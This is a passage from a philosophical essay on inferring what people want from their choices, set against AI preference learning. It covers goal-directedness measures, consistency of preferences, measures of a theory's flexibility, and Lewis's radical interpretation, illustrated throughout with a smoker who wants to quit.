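| Black-box | 28.6 | 71.4 | 30 | 41.4 |

The black box scores about 8 bits better, even with a larger penalty for complexity, but nobody can use it to work out whether a carton of cigarettes would be a kind present. Steiner therefore accepts that the search for competent preferences has to be restricted to agent-shaped models from the start. A model that doesn't represent wants is ineligible however well it scores, and the score is used only to rank the remaining models.

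Wants summarise people very compactly, so the charge for complexity may be enough to favour agent-shaped models on a short record, but it won't necessarily do so on a long one. In the example, the agent-shaped model saves 0.53 bits per choice and the black box saves 0.71. After 40 choices at these rates, the agent-shaped model would have a net saving of 1.2 bits and the black box a net loss of 1.5. The black box needs 55 choices to make up for its extra 10-bit charge, and its lead keeps growing after that. Real people may not be like the smoker in this example, but Centaur's success against models that do contain values suggests that the problem is more than hypothetical.

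Steiner had already doubted the appeal to efficiency in an earlier post, *The Artificial Intentional Stance*. Steiner accepts there that people may think in terms of beliefs and desires because it is efficient, but adds that "it's not a unique solution", since the psychological models people use have changed over history. A machine searching for the most efficient description of people might find one that no human would recognise.

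### Predictive preferences and important ones

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, arrived at nearly the same count while trying to measure how far a system pursues a given goal. They measure how much better than chance one can predict the system by assuming that it pursues the goal, using whichever assumed level of reliability predicts best. A mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits per move. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A smoker whose wants account for 90% of her yes-or-no choices scores 0.53 bits per choice, as in the example, though MacDermott and colleagues subtract nothing for complexity.

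Multiplying all the utilities by 2 provably leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't measure how much the cheese matters to the mouse. Steiner says the same of competence, which measures how useful a preference is to the person making the prediction and doesn't account for the feelings of the person being predicted.

Suppose a commuter takes the window seat on 99% of her journeys. Over a year of two journeys a day, a model that includes this preference saves about 670 bits compared with predicting by coin toss. Predicting whether she will decide to have a child, treated as a single yes-or-no choice, can save at most 1 bit. Ranking her preferences by competence would therefore put the window seat above the decision about having a child.

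Steiner nevertheless thinks there is a limit, and asks how important a preference can be if it is almost useless for predicting what someone does. That is a fair question about a wish for a child, since a strong one would also affect where the commuter lives, how she saves and what she talks about, and so would help predict those choices too. The question is a weaker challenge to a value she has only begun to form or has never had a chance to act on.

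### What she could have done, and what she believed

Inferring what someone wants from what she does requires some idea of what else she could have done. Steiner points out that there are physically possible actions that would cure cancer, and that not taking them doesn't show a preference for cancer. For instance, some sequence of keystrokes would spell out a cure, and no law of physics prevents a smoker from typing it. If a model counted this among her options, it would imply that she doesn't mind cancer, or that she is extraordinarily bad at getting what she wants. So a model that treats a human as an agent must also include human limits, which Steiner leaves to common sense.

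Common sense is enough to list the available actions in the keystroke case, but not in the smoker's. Smoking the cigarette after coffee is some evidence that she wants it if she is able to refuse it, and no evidence otherwise. Much of the dispute between the contented-smoker and lapsing-quitter models could therefore depend on a list of available actions that both sides had taken for granted.

One proposal is to measure ability separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a 2025 method, developed for language models, that estimates what a system can do under controlled conditions, works out the best it could do with those abilities, and compares that with what it actually does. One could test the smoker's ability by paying her to go without a cigarette after coffee, although success would show only that she can refuse when paid.

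Beliefs cause a similar problem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 on their measure for a goal that its decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply with the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so every route scores 0, and the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one strolling about. They add that a score of 0 can't show that this mouse isn't after cheese, because no behaviour could have scored higher.

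The objection seems right, and it applies to the cases the criterion is supposed to cover. A smoker who searches her coat pockets at midnight wants a cigarette even if there is none in the house. The measure misses this because it is based on what would actually produce a cigarette, while her search makes sense only given what she believes. A model can represent her as wrong about how to get a cigarette only if it allows her beliefs to differ from the facts. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) accordingly treats goals and beliefs together, as one description that an observer may choose to apply to a system, and aims to express this idea mathematically.

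### What makes a model agent-shaped?

Competence depends on a class of agent-shaped models that nobody has defined exactly. Steiner calls the definition "somewhat magical", meaning that it ought to be possible but nobody yet knows how to do it. *Goodhart*, the last post in the series, lists finding agent-shaped models of people inside a larger model of the world among its unsolved problems. When a reader asked about a formal version, Steiner said it would still contain parameters that hide hard problems, such as a measure of how agent-shaped a model is.

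The gap matters because a black box can still qualify as agent-shaped under a loose definition. Suppose the definition requires only a component labelled "reward" and another that turns rewards into actions. Someone could take the black box from the example, add a reward for whatever it predicts, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. If these additions take 5 bits, the modified black box still scores about 36, compared with 33 for the model in which the smoker wants to quit. It would be the most competent model of her, but its preferences would only restate its predictions of what she does.

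MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem. They note that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions if the class of possible goals is wide enough. To avoid this, they let the observer define goals over a set of variables that excludes those actions, such as the system's location. This rules out the simplest form of the problem, but its success depends on which variables the observer chooses. If one of them is whether the smoker has a lit cigarette in her hand, wanting that variable to be as it is comes very close to wanting whatever she does.

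Dennett's complaint about the lectern suggests a better test, which is to delete a model's wants and see what is lost. Without its wants, the disguised black box is 5 bits shorter and predicts just as well, so the wants contributed nothing. The lapsing-quitter model needs its wants to explain why the quitter declines most of the cigarettes she is offered. The test also works on single preferences. Adding a secret wish for rain on Mars to the model of the quitter makes it longer without improving its predictions.

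But even a thermostat might pass this test, since "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is a short and useful summary of what it does. Dennett accepts thermostats as a degenerate case. He notes that the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" that the room is cold is barely about rooms or cold. If it could also see occupants shivering, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping, it could do fewer other jobs unaltered, and its states would be more fully about heat. On this view, agency is a matter of degree and doesn't begin at any particular number of connections to the world.

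The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under his "unity condition", talk of wants is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The thermostat fails this test if a description of its mechanism already covers everything it does, as seems likely. The smoker passes because she hurries to the shop before nine, borrows from a neighbour and searches her coat, and these movements have little in common except that each might get her a cigarette. In a similar example from Dennett, a stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market.

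Bennett's condition is probably the best short account of what "agent-shaped" should mean. It explains why the disguised black box is not agent-shaped, since a separate reward for each action unifies nothing. But a computer could not apply the condition, because somebody has to decide which episodes are "otherwise disparate". The condition also fails to rule out the flipped version of the lapsing quitter, whose wants unify her behaviour exactly as well as the original ones do. MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure gives the same score for perfectly pursuing a goal as for perfectly thwarting it, suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse at its supposed goal than random behaviour would. This simple change rules out some reversed goals by assuming that agents generally do better than chance, which is an assumption about planners.

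One can also stipulate how agents behave and then calculate the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises a method of this kind that Orseau and others published in 2018. In this method, agents choose the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. This gives "agent" an exact meaning, but the definition poorly fits a smoker who lapses mostly after coffee, because her errors aren't random. Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small simulated grids.

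### How finely to describe a want

Even with an agreed definition, an observer would have to decide how specifically to describe a want. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether their mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, cheese right now, or just an end to its hunger. The smoker may want a cigarette, a particular brand, nicotine, or ten minutes away from her desk. In both cases, each description is reasonable, and on an ordinary day they may all predict the same behaviour.

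Scoring preferences by how well they predict behaviour can favour one that is too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that earned a reward for reaching any of several goal squares in a grid. As they added goal squares, the agent's score for pursuing its true goal fell, because reaching one of many squares is weak evidence of trying to reach them. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score for that goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent that cared about only those. By the same logic, a woman who would be happy with any brand but always buys the one nearest the till would seem to want only that brand.

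Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's framework. They are right that counting bits can't determine which framework to use. But once someone has specified the models, the record of behaviour and the complexity penalty, it is a fact that one model saves 53 bits and another saves 71. Dennett similarly holds that people are free to treat something as an agent or not, but that how well they predict it when they do is objective.

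That kind of objectivity still allows more than one answer. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, each with a compact account of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, both predict her well over the years, and each man treats his own wrong predictions as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. "Ella wants to die" has a clear meaning in both accounts but is true only in Brown's. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may have been right on just as many other occasions when they differed, with no pattern that would help either man improve his account. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs and desires.

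## Consistent preferences and how easily they are found

Economists usually want each of a person's preferences to have a clear meaning and all of them to fit together into a ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no such ranking. Consistency is an attractive criterion because an observer can apparently check it without any opinion about which drink is better.

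### Three conditions

Write x ≽ y if she finds x at least as good as y. She strictly prefers x if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x doesn't, and she is indifferent if both hold. Full consistency has three parts:

- Completeness: for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Description independence: if two descriptions refer to the same option, it has the same place in her ranking under both.

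A shopper who buys mince labelled 80% lean and refuses the same mince labelled 20% fat violates the third condition.

Completeness is the easiest to doubt. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that some of a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Someone choosing between two careers may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for one career would make her prefer it, but she may still be undecided after the raise is offered. They also deny that rationality requires a single coherent ranking of everything.

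A gap in a ranking is less serious than a contradiction, and in 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a weaker condition that allows gaps but rules out contradictions. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) restates the condition, which is that if a chain of preferences returns to its starting point, every link in it must be indifference. Suzumura proved that the gaps can be filled to give a complete, transitive ranking if and only if the preferences meet this condition. The woman torn between careers can meet it, but the tea drinker does not.

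### What is wrong with a cycle

Suppose a waiter wants to bring the tea drinker whatever would satisfy her best. She prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee, so whichever drink he brings, she would prefer another. A model of her preferences that contains this cycle is therefore useless for choosing among all three drinks on her behalf.

That is a good reason to want a consistent model, but a poor reason to believe one. The waiter's difficulty doesn't show that her preferences aren't cyclical. If he insists on a ranking, he has to reverse one of her three preferences, and each reversal puts a different drink on top. Reversing her preference for tea over coffee makes coffee the best drink, and the other two reversals make it juice or tea. Nothing she has done tells him which to reverse. He would do better to keep the cycle and hope that the kitchen runs out of something, because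 once the juice is gone she clearly wants tea. (She may herself dislike going round in circles, which would be a better reason to look for a ranking.)

A model of preferences can also be consistent and still give no guidance. The black-box model of the smoker assigns a reward of zero to everything, so it ranks every option equally, and that ranking is complete and transitive.

### The last apple

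An observer sees a person's choices but not her ranking, so consistency has to be defined in terms of choices. The usual definition is the contraction property, under which someone who picks y from a menu of x, y and z should still pick y when only x and y are available. If she picks exactly one option from every possible menu, her choices have this property if and only if some ranking explains them all.

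Amartya Sen describes a diner whose choices violate the consistency condition. When the fruit basket reaches her with one apple left, she takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. She would have taken that same apple if there had been a second one in the basket. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes that the idea of consistency internal to choice is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

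In another of Sen's cases, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. This also violates the contraction property, but she would learn something about her host from the longer menu, whereas the diner learned nothing about the apple. Bossert and Suzumura point out that she may rank the consequences consistently, with tea in a drug-free house above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house where people take cocaine. A model that includes her beliefs can handle this case without any new kind of preference.

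For the diner, Bossert and Suzumura add a norm, which they define as a list of pairs, each with a menu and an option that one must not take from it. Her norm has one pair, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. A ranking then has to explain only her choices among permitted options, so she can prefer an apple to nothing whatever the menu.

This account of the diner seems right, but the method allows any list of prohibitions. If we suppose that a norm forbids a person everything she didn't choose from each menu, then a ranking on which all options tie explains all her choices, whatever they are. This is the black-box model again, with prohibitions in place of the planner. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend arbitrary norms, but somebody still has to judge that good manners is a plausible norm and that a ban on everything she didn't choose is not.

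### Maurice stays at home

An observer can also keep the same rules and change the options. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines an example from the philosopher John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice chooses staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home, so his preferences form a cycle.

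Maurice replies that the observer has miscounted his options. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward, while turning down Rome has no such drawback. He therefore ranks four things:

home (Rome declined) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountaineering declined).

This ranking has no cycle and produces all three of his choices. It doesn't violate description independence either, because Maurice denies that the two ways of staying at home are the same option. Description independence can rule out a ranking only after someone has decided which descriptions refer to the same option.

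Broome's worry was "Where will it all end?" If Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying at home, another person may label every option with the menu it came from. Three options compared in pairs then become six, since each appears on two menus. Each labelled option appears on only one menu, so no two choices can conflict, whatever the person does. Of the 15 possible pairs of labelled options, only three are choices anyone could face. The observer can fill in the other 12 however he likes, including the comparison between staying home having declined Rome and staying home having declined mountaineering.

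Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, make the same complaint about Sen's cases. They observe that after the redescription the contraction property holds "vacuously", because no menu is now part of another. The contented-smoker model redescribes options in the same way. It gives lighting up a separate reward in each situation, so a cigarette after coffee and a cigarette in front of her sister are different options, and no pattern of smoking could make her inconsistent.

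### Differences worth caring about

To fix this, Broome restricts the labels with a principle of individuation: two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is reasonable for Maurice to mind looking like a coward, staying at home counts as two different outcomes and his preferences are transitive; otherwise it counts as one outcome and his preferences remain cyclic. Broome also offers an alternative that allows any number of labels but requires a person to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference.

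Both versions block the trick, since hardly anyone thinks the mere composition of a menu is worth caring about. But both require a judgement about what is worth caring about, and consistency was attractive because it seemed to require no such judgement. Two observers with the same record of Maurice's choices can disagree about whether he is consistent because they make different normative assumptions about whether a reputation for courage is worth caring about. The remedy may not even exclude the contented-smoker model, since many smokers find that a cigarette goes especially well with coffee, and that seems a reasonable thing to care about.

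Broome meant this as an argument against the view, usually traced to David Hume, that any preferences are rational so long as they are consistent with one another. Someone who holds this view can't accept Broome's restrictions, because they forbid certain preferences even when those are consistent with the rest. But without some restriction, consistency forbids no pattern of choices. Broome concludes that anyone who holds this view must either allow every pattern of choices or give up the view.

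James Dreier tried to defend her position by letting Maurice decide whether his preferences are acceptable. They are if he cares about what he is turning down, but not if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle. To find out, one asks him about a choice he can never face, between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome declined. Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She would love Rome, but being there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. For her the special option is Rome with home declined, which Dreier's question about staying at home doesn't cover.

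Dreier could ask her about every labelled pair, as Mamou allows, though that makes the test much more demanding. Three options already require 12 imaginary comparisons, and an observer has only the person's word for the answers. Still, Dreier's proposal seems better than Broome's for finding out what Maurice wants, because it depends on whether Maurice minds looking like a coward rather than on whether he ought to mind, which is a question about courage.

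Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the person cares about, and so provides no way to judge whether a description is good. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, responding to Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the simple rule that people maximise expected utility and place the restrictions on the utility function. A theorist could then let Maurice distinguish any number of ways of staying at home, but would have to specify how much each feature could matter.

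### What a redescription commits one to

A redescription becomes riskier once somebody turns it into a theory. Baccelli and Mongin show this with a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, a person can have 100 million francs for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she can have an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second.

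No fixed values for the sums of money fit both answers. Let nothing be worth 0, 100 million be worth 1 and 500 million be worth u. Taking the certain sum requires

1 > 0.10u + 0.89,

so u must be below 1.1. Preferring the 10% chance in the second choice requires 0.10u > 0.11, so u must be above 1.1.

The obvious redescription is that winning nothing after refusing a certain fortune is worse than just winning nothing. If u is 1.2, giving the worse outcome any value below −1 makes both answers consistent. A freely chosen number can always do this. But when Baccelli and Mongin replaced the free number with existing theories of regret and disappointment, the resulting theory could either keep the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's pair of choices, but not both.

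When an economist proposes a model in which people make mistakes, critics often reply that a standard model of rational people would fit the same facts. Spiegler (2011), in *‘But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?’*, answers this criticism using a market model in which consumers are only boundedly rational. He argues that standard models that seem at first to explain the same facts tend to bring "extra baggage" that nothing in those facts supports. He wants economists to place a heavier burden of proof on such rationalisations when they are offered as refutations.

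Maurice's ranking has implications of this kind. If a friend is about to telephone with an invitation, Maurice should hope that it is to Rome, because he would then stay at home, the outcome he ranks highest. If the invitation were to go mountaineering, he would go, which he ranks third of the four outcomes. So he should be willing to pay something to stop his mountaineering friends from calling. If he isn't, his explanation about cowardice is doubtful, or needs another label. The contented smoker's supposed tastes for keeping the peace and being seen to try should also appear elsewhere in her life, and an observer who proposes them should have to check whether they do.

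A fair test would penalize any model for its flexibility, not only those that portray people as rational. The lapsing-quitter model, for example, has a special clause about coffee, and one could add another clause for every cigarette she smokes.

### Selten's score

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a charge of this sort in 1991. His measure of predictive success is

m = r − a,

where r is the share of people whose choices fit the theory and a is the share of all possible patterns of choice that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything fits everyone and scores 1 − 1 = 0.

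Suppose researchers ask people to choose between each pair of three drinks. There are three pairs with two possible answers each, so there are 2³ = 8 patterns. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six are transitive, one for each way of ranking the drinks. People who chose by tossing coins would therefore be transitive 75% of the time. If 95% of people are transitive, the theory that preferences are transitive scores 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.

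A riskier theory can score higher than this while fitting far fewer people. The theory that everybody ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third allows one pattern in eight. It scores 0.40 − 0.125 = 0.275 even if only 40% of people fit it.

Transitivity also becomes more demanding as the number of options grows:

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Score if 95% are transitive |
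|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 0.83 |

Consistency isn't always easy to find, so finding it in choices among five drinks is informative, provided that the observer fixed the list of drinks beforehand. If the observer can treat the same drink on different menus as different options, every pattern of choices counts as consistent and the score returns to 0.

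Selten's measure counts only exact matches, which causes trouble when answers are numbers. Suppose people name the certain sum they would find exactly as good as a gamble, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent. A theory with a few adjustable numbers covers a surface with no volume in the space of possible answers. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that every such theory then counts as maximally restrictive, even if its surface passes close to nearly every answer people might give.

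### Fitting people who don't exist

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore measure distance. They generate imaginary behaviour at random, subject to a few basic rules such as that people prefer more money to less, and see how closely a model can be adjusted to fit it. For each imaginary pattern f they calculate

δ = (distance from f to the model's closest version) ÷ (distance from f to a naive rule).

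The restrictiveness of a model is the average of δ over the imaginary patterns. It is 0 if the model can fit any pattern and 1 if the model never does better than the naive rule. A second measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves on real people. A good model should score high on both measures, which means that it predicts real people well but cannot fit most of the imaginary patterns closely.

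They tried this on 25 gambles from an earlier experiment, using the gamble's average payoff as the naive rule. Their main model was a version of prospect theory with three adjustable numbers. One describes how quickly extra money loses its value, and the other two describe how people distort probabilities. On real answers, the model reduced the average squared error from the naive rule's 98.32 to 63.75. The best possible figure was 61.87, so the model was 95% complete. But its restrictiveness was only 0.29, which means it was also 71% complete, on average, on made-up answers.

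The table's last column is a model's restrictiveness minus its shortfall on real people. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this as one of several ways to combine the two.

| What the model can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of money and both distortions of probability | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Value of money and one distortion | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
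| Both distortions only | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Value of money only | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The last row is expected utility, the standard theory of a consistent gambler. It rules out a great deal, but it fits the real answers no better than it fits random ones. The model with only the two distortions does best. Adding the third number improves accuracy very little and makes the model much less restrictive.

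These figures depend on the analyst's choices. Small changes in how the imaginary answers were drawn moved prospect theory's restrictiveness between 0.17 and 0.41, and on gambles with three outcomes it was 0.50. When Einsiedler used the midpoint between the two prizes as the naive rule, instead of the average payoff, expected utility became about 62% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues compare choosing the imaginary behaviour to choosing which alternatives a statistical test should guard against, which requires judgement and prior knowledge.

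Einsiedler also directly measured how much is ruled out by dominance, a consistency condition requiring that improving a gamble's prizes or its odds never lowers its value. The restrictiveness of dominance alone was only 0.046, and every one of 1,000 randomly generated patterns was close to one that satisfied it. None satisfied it exactly, so counting only exact matches would make the condition look extremely strict.

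Claims about what people are like accounted for far more of the exclusion. Each theory has adjustable numbers, and Einsiedler treated the values that earlier researchers considered plausible as part of the theory. This raised the restrictiveness of prospect theory from 0.14 to 0.96 and that of expected utility from 0.34 to 0.88, making prospect theory the more restrictive of the two. (The order depends on how one combines a theory's form with its plausible values, but the form would need more than five times the weight to restore the original order.) Prospect theory was still 64% complete when its values came from earlier research and none were fitted to the new answers.

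Selten's measure also applies to the smoker. Suppose an observer records whether she smokes in each of ten situations, so that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies are possible. A contented-smoker model with a separate taste for each situation allows all of them and scores 0. So does a lapsing-quitter model if the observer can choose any number of cues after the event. If he limits the quitter to at most one cue, only 11 policies remain, and the model scores 1 − 11/1,024, or about 0.99, if it fits what she does. But he can limit the contented smoker in the same way, by supposing that she prefers not to smoke except in at most one situation where she enjoys it. That model allows the same 11 policies and gets the same score, as does the flipped version of the quitter.

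## Charity and rationality as rules for interpreting people

The models of the lapsing quitter and her flipped version predict the same cigarettes and score equally on every measure of flexibility, yet nobody takes the flipped version seriously. Some philosophers would say that the word "want" is misused in the flipped version, because part of wanting something is tending to do whatever one thinks will bring it about. On this view, the idea of someone who nearly always does what she wants least is close to contradictory. If these philosophers are right, some criteria need no independent justification, because a model that fails them doesn't describe beliefs and desires at all.

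### Karl's arm goes up

David Lewis posed the problem in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". An interpreter knows every physical fact about an ordinary man named Karl and his surroundings, but no facts stated in mental terms. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Nobody could do this in practice, but Lewis was asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl desires one thing and not another.

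In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott sets out the two main constraints that Lewis placed on the answer. One is rationalization, which requires that the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should be a good idea given those beliefs and desires. Lewis put this in terms of expected utility, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. No action open to Karl should have a higher expected utility than the one he performs.

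Under the other constraint, charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Roughly, the interpreter ascribes to Karl what he himself would believe and want in Karl's place, so the two can still disagree. Lewis suggested that Karl should form beliefs from his experiences in the same way we form beliefs from ours, and that Karl's desires should follow from his beliefs and a set of basic values he shares with us. If every doctor Karl ever met had recommended cigarettes for asthma, a charitable interpreter would expect him to believe them and to want a cigarette when he wheezed.

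Rationalization alone allows far too many interpretations. Karl's raised arm makes sense if he wants a taxi and sees one coming, but also if he wants lightning to strike him and thinks a raised arm attracts it. Charity counts against the second interpretation, because nothing in an ordinary life would lead a man to want that. In later work Lewis added that some basic desires are unintelligible, such as "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud". He also ruled against gerrymandered desires, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks.

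### Davidson's truth and Dennett's predictions

Donald Davidson's version of charity is stronger than Lewis's. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe it in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, the interpreter assigns meanings to Karl's sentences so that as many as possible of the sentences he accepts are true. Suppose Karl's teachers all told him that whales are fish. For Davidson, it counts against an interpretation if a sentence Karl accepts means "whales are fish", though making his other sentences true may outweigh this. For Lewis, it is not a defect, because anyone with those teachers would believe the same.

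Davidson's interpreter needs to know which sentences Karl accepts before knowing what they mean. Davidson proposed to find out by watching Karl choose which sentences he would prefer to be true. The pattern of choices is supposed to reveal a word that means "not both", which the interpreter can use to define "and", "or" and "not". The choices are then supposed to show how confident Karl is of each sentence.

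Dennett's intentional stance also begins with what a person ought to believe and want, but he offers it as a way to predict people. He holds that having beliefs and desires is little more than being reliably predictable in this way. The stance therefore doesn't help us choose among the four smoker models, which predict equally well.

Armstrong distinguishes between taking a stance towards somebody to predict him and taking one to find out what would satisfy him, two purposes that Dennett's account combines. Armstrong calls the second the preference stance, and it doesn't assume that the person is rational. Imagine a father who plays chess with his daughter and always loses in the endgame. To predict his moves, we can assume that he wants to win and plays endgames badly. But he may be losing on purpose, in which case giving him a book on endgames wouldn't satisfy him.

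Armstrong suspects that the two stances feel alike because people's goals and their expectations of one another evolved together, with one mental process serving both. If so, an interpreter may take good predictions as proof that he knows what people want. This is also a problem for charity, because Lewis drew his constraints from everyday psychology. Elliott describes everyday psychology as a tool for explaining and predicting people, so its success at that doesn't show that it identifies what would satisfy them.

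### The argument in steps

Lewis's reply would be that the constraints follow from what beliefs and desires are. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are names for whatever inner states come close enough to playing the roles that everyday psychology describes.
2. Those roles are mostly rational. Beliefs and desires typically cause actions that serve the desires if the beliefs are true, evidence typically produces reasonable beliefs, and basic desires are typically ones that other people can understand.
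3. So a correct interpretation must make people in general mostly rational and intelligible.
4. The physical facts and these constraints together single out one interpretation, except where there is no definite fact about what someone believes or wants.
5. So the physical facts determine what Karl believes and desires.

The history of the word "gene" makes the claim about names seem less strange. Biologists used the word to mean whatever passes traits from parents to offspring decades before anyone knew that genes were made of DNA.

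The claim about rationality is easy to exaggerate. Elliott complains that critics often take Lewis to mean that the best interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible. Lewis in fact warned against over-rationalizing, and wrote that everyday psychology credits people with only "a modicum of rationality". Everybody knows that people forget things and give in to temptation, so a correct interpretation should include some of this. (How people really interpret each other is partly a question for psychologists.)

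Karl may be less rational than most people. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares him to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its circuits stores the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. The state still stores that number in a defective calculator, even if it does something else there. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to desiring fame in most human beings, even if nothing he does suggests it.

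The smoker might count as wanting to quit because she is in a state that normally leads people to stop smoking, even though coffee always defeats it in her case. An observer who knew only her policy could never discover this, since the evidence is partly in her head and partly in other people's. Lewis admits that human brains may differ too much for such comparisons, in which case Karl's "kind" would contain only Karl and versions of him in other possible circumstances.

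The claim that the constraints single out one interpretation has the least support. Lewis conjectured that if any interpretation satisfied rationalization and charity perfectly, only one would, but he gave no proof. He also treated any failure of the conjecture as showing only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints, which means no counterexample could refute it.

### Nine times p, plus one

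Decision theory seems to offer the missing proof. Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954 gave representation theorems, which show that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity, then exactly one set of probabilities and one set of utilities (apart from the choice of scale) reproduce all of those preferences by maximising expected utility. The theorems don't establish that these numbers are the person's beliefs and desires.

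Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that this uniqueness depends on assuming the expected utility rule. Take any probability p and replace it with

b = 9p + 1.

These new degrees of belief run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. They aren't probabilities, since the figures for "rain" and "no rain" add up to 11 instead of 1. Now change the rule for combining them with utilities, so that the person subtracts 1 from each b before weighting the utility u of each outcome:

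Σ (b − 1)u = Σ 9pu = 9 × Σ pu.

Every option's score is nine times its expected utility, so the options keep their order and the person makes exactly the same choices.

Suppose the smoker has run out of cigarettes and thinks there is a 30% chance that the shop is still open. A successful trip is worth 10 to her, a wasted one −5, and staying at home 0. The expected utility of going is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so she stays at home. In Zynda's version, her degrees of belief are 3.7 that the shop is open and 7.3 that it is shut. The new rule subtracts 1 from each before multiplying, which gives 2.7 × 10 − 6.3 × 5 = −4.5, so she still stays at home. The rule has to change along with the beliefs, because the old rule applied to the new numbers gives 37 − 36.5 = 0.5, and she would go.

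9p + 1 can be seen as just p in other units, like a Celsius temperature converted to Fahrenheit, but more drastic transformations also work. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a probability of 50% into 0, 90% into 8 and certainty into infinity. This preserves the order of someone's degrees of belief but very little else.

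According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda concludes that only what all such representations share is real. We could then say that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely, or that she is more confident of rain than her brother is. They reply that these differences show up in how people think. Hardly anyone would hesitate over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but deciding whether Bush or Dick Cheney is more likely to be an alien takes longer. This seems a good reason to believe that people's beliefs involve more than a ranking of what they find more or less likely. A later paper, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, expands on Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two representations express the same thing in different ways.

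Zynda's example does not change the utilities, so the smoker wants the same things in both versions. But as in the flipped models, a change to one part of the description cancels a change to another.

### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

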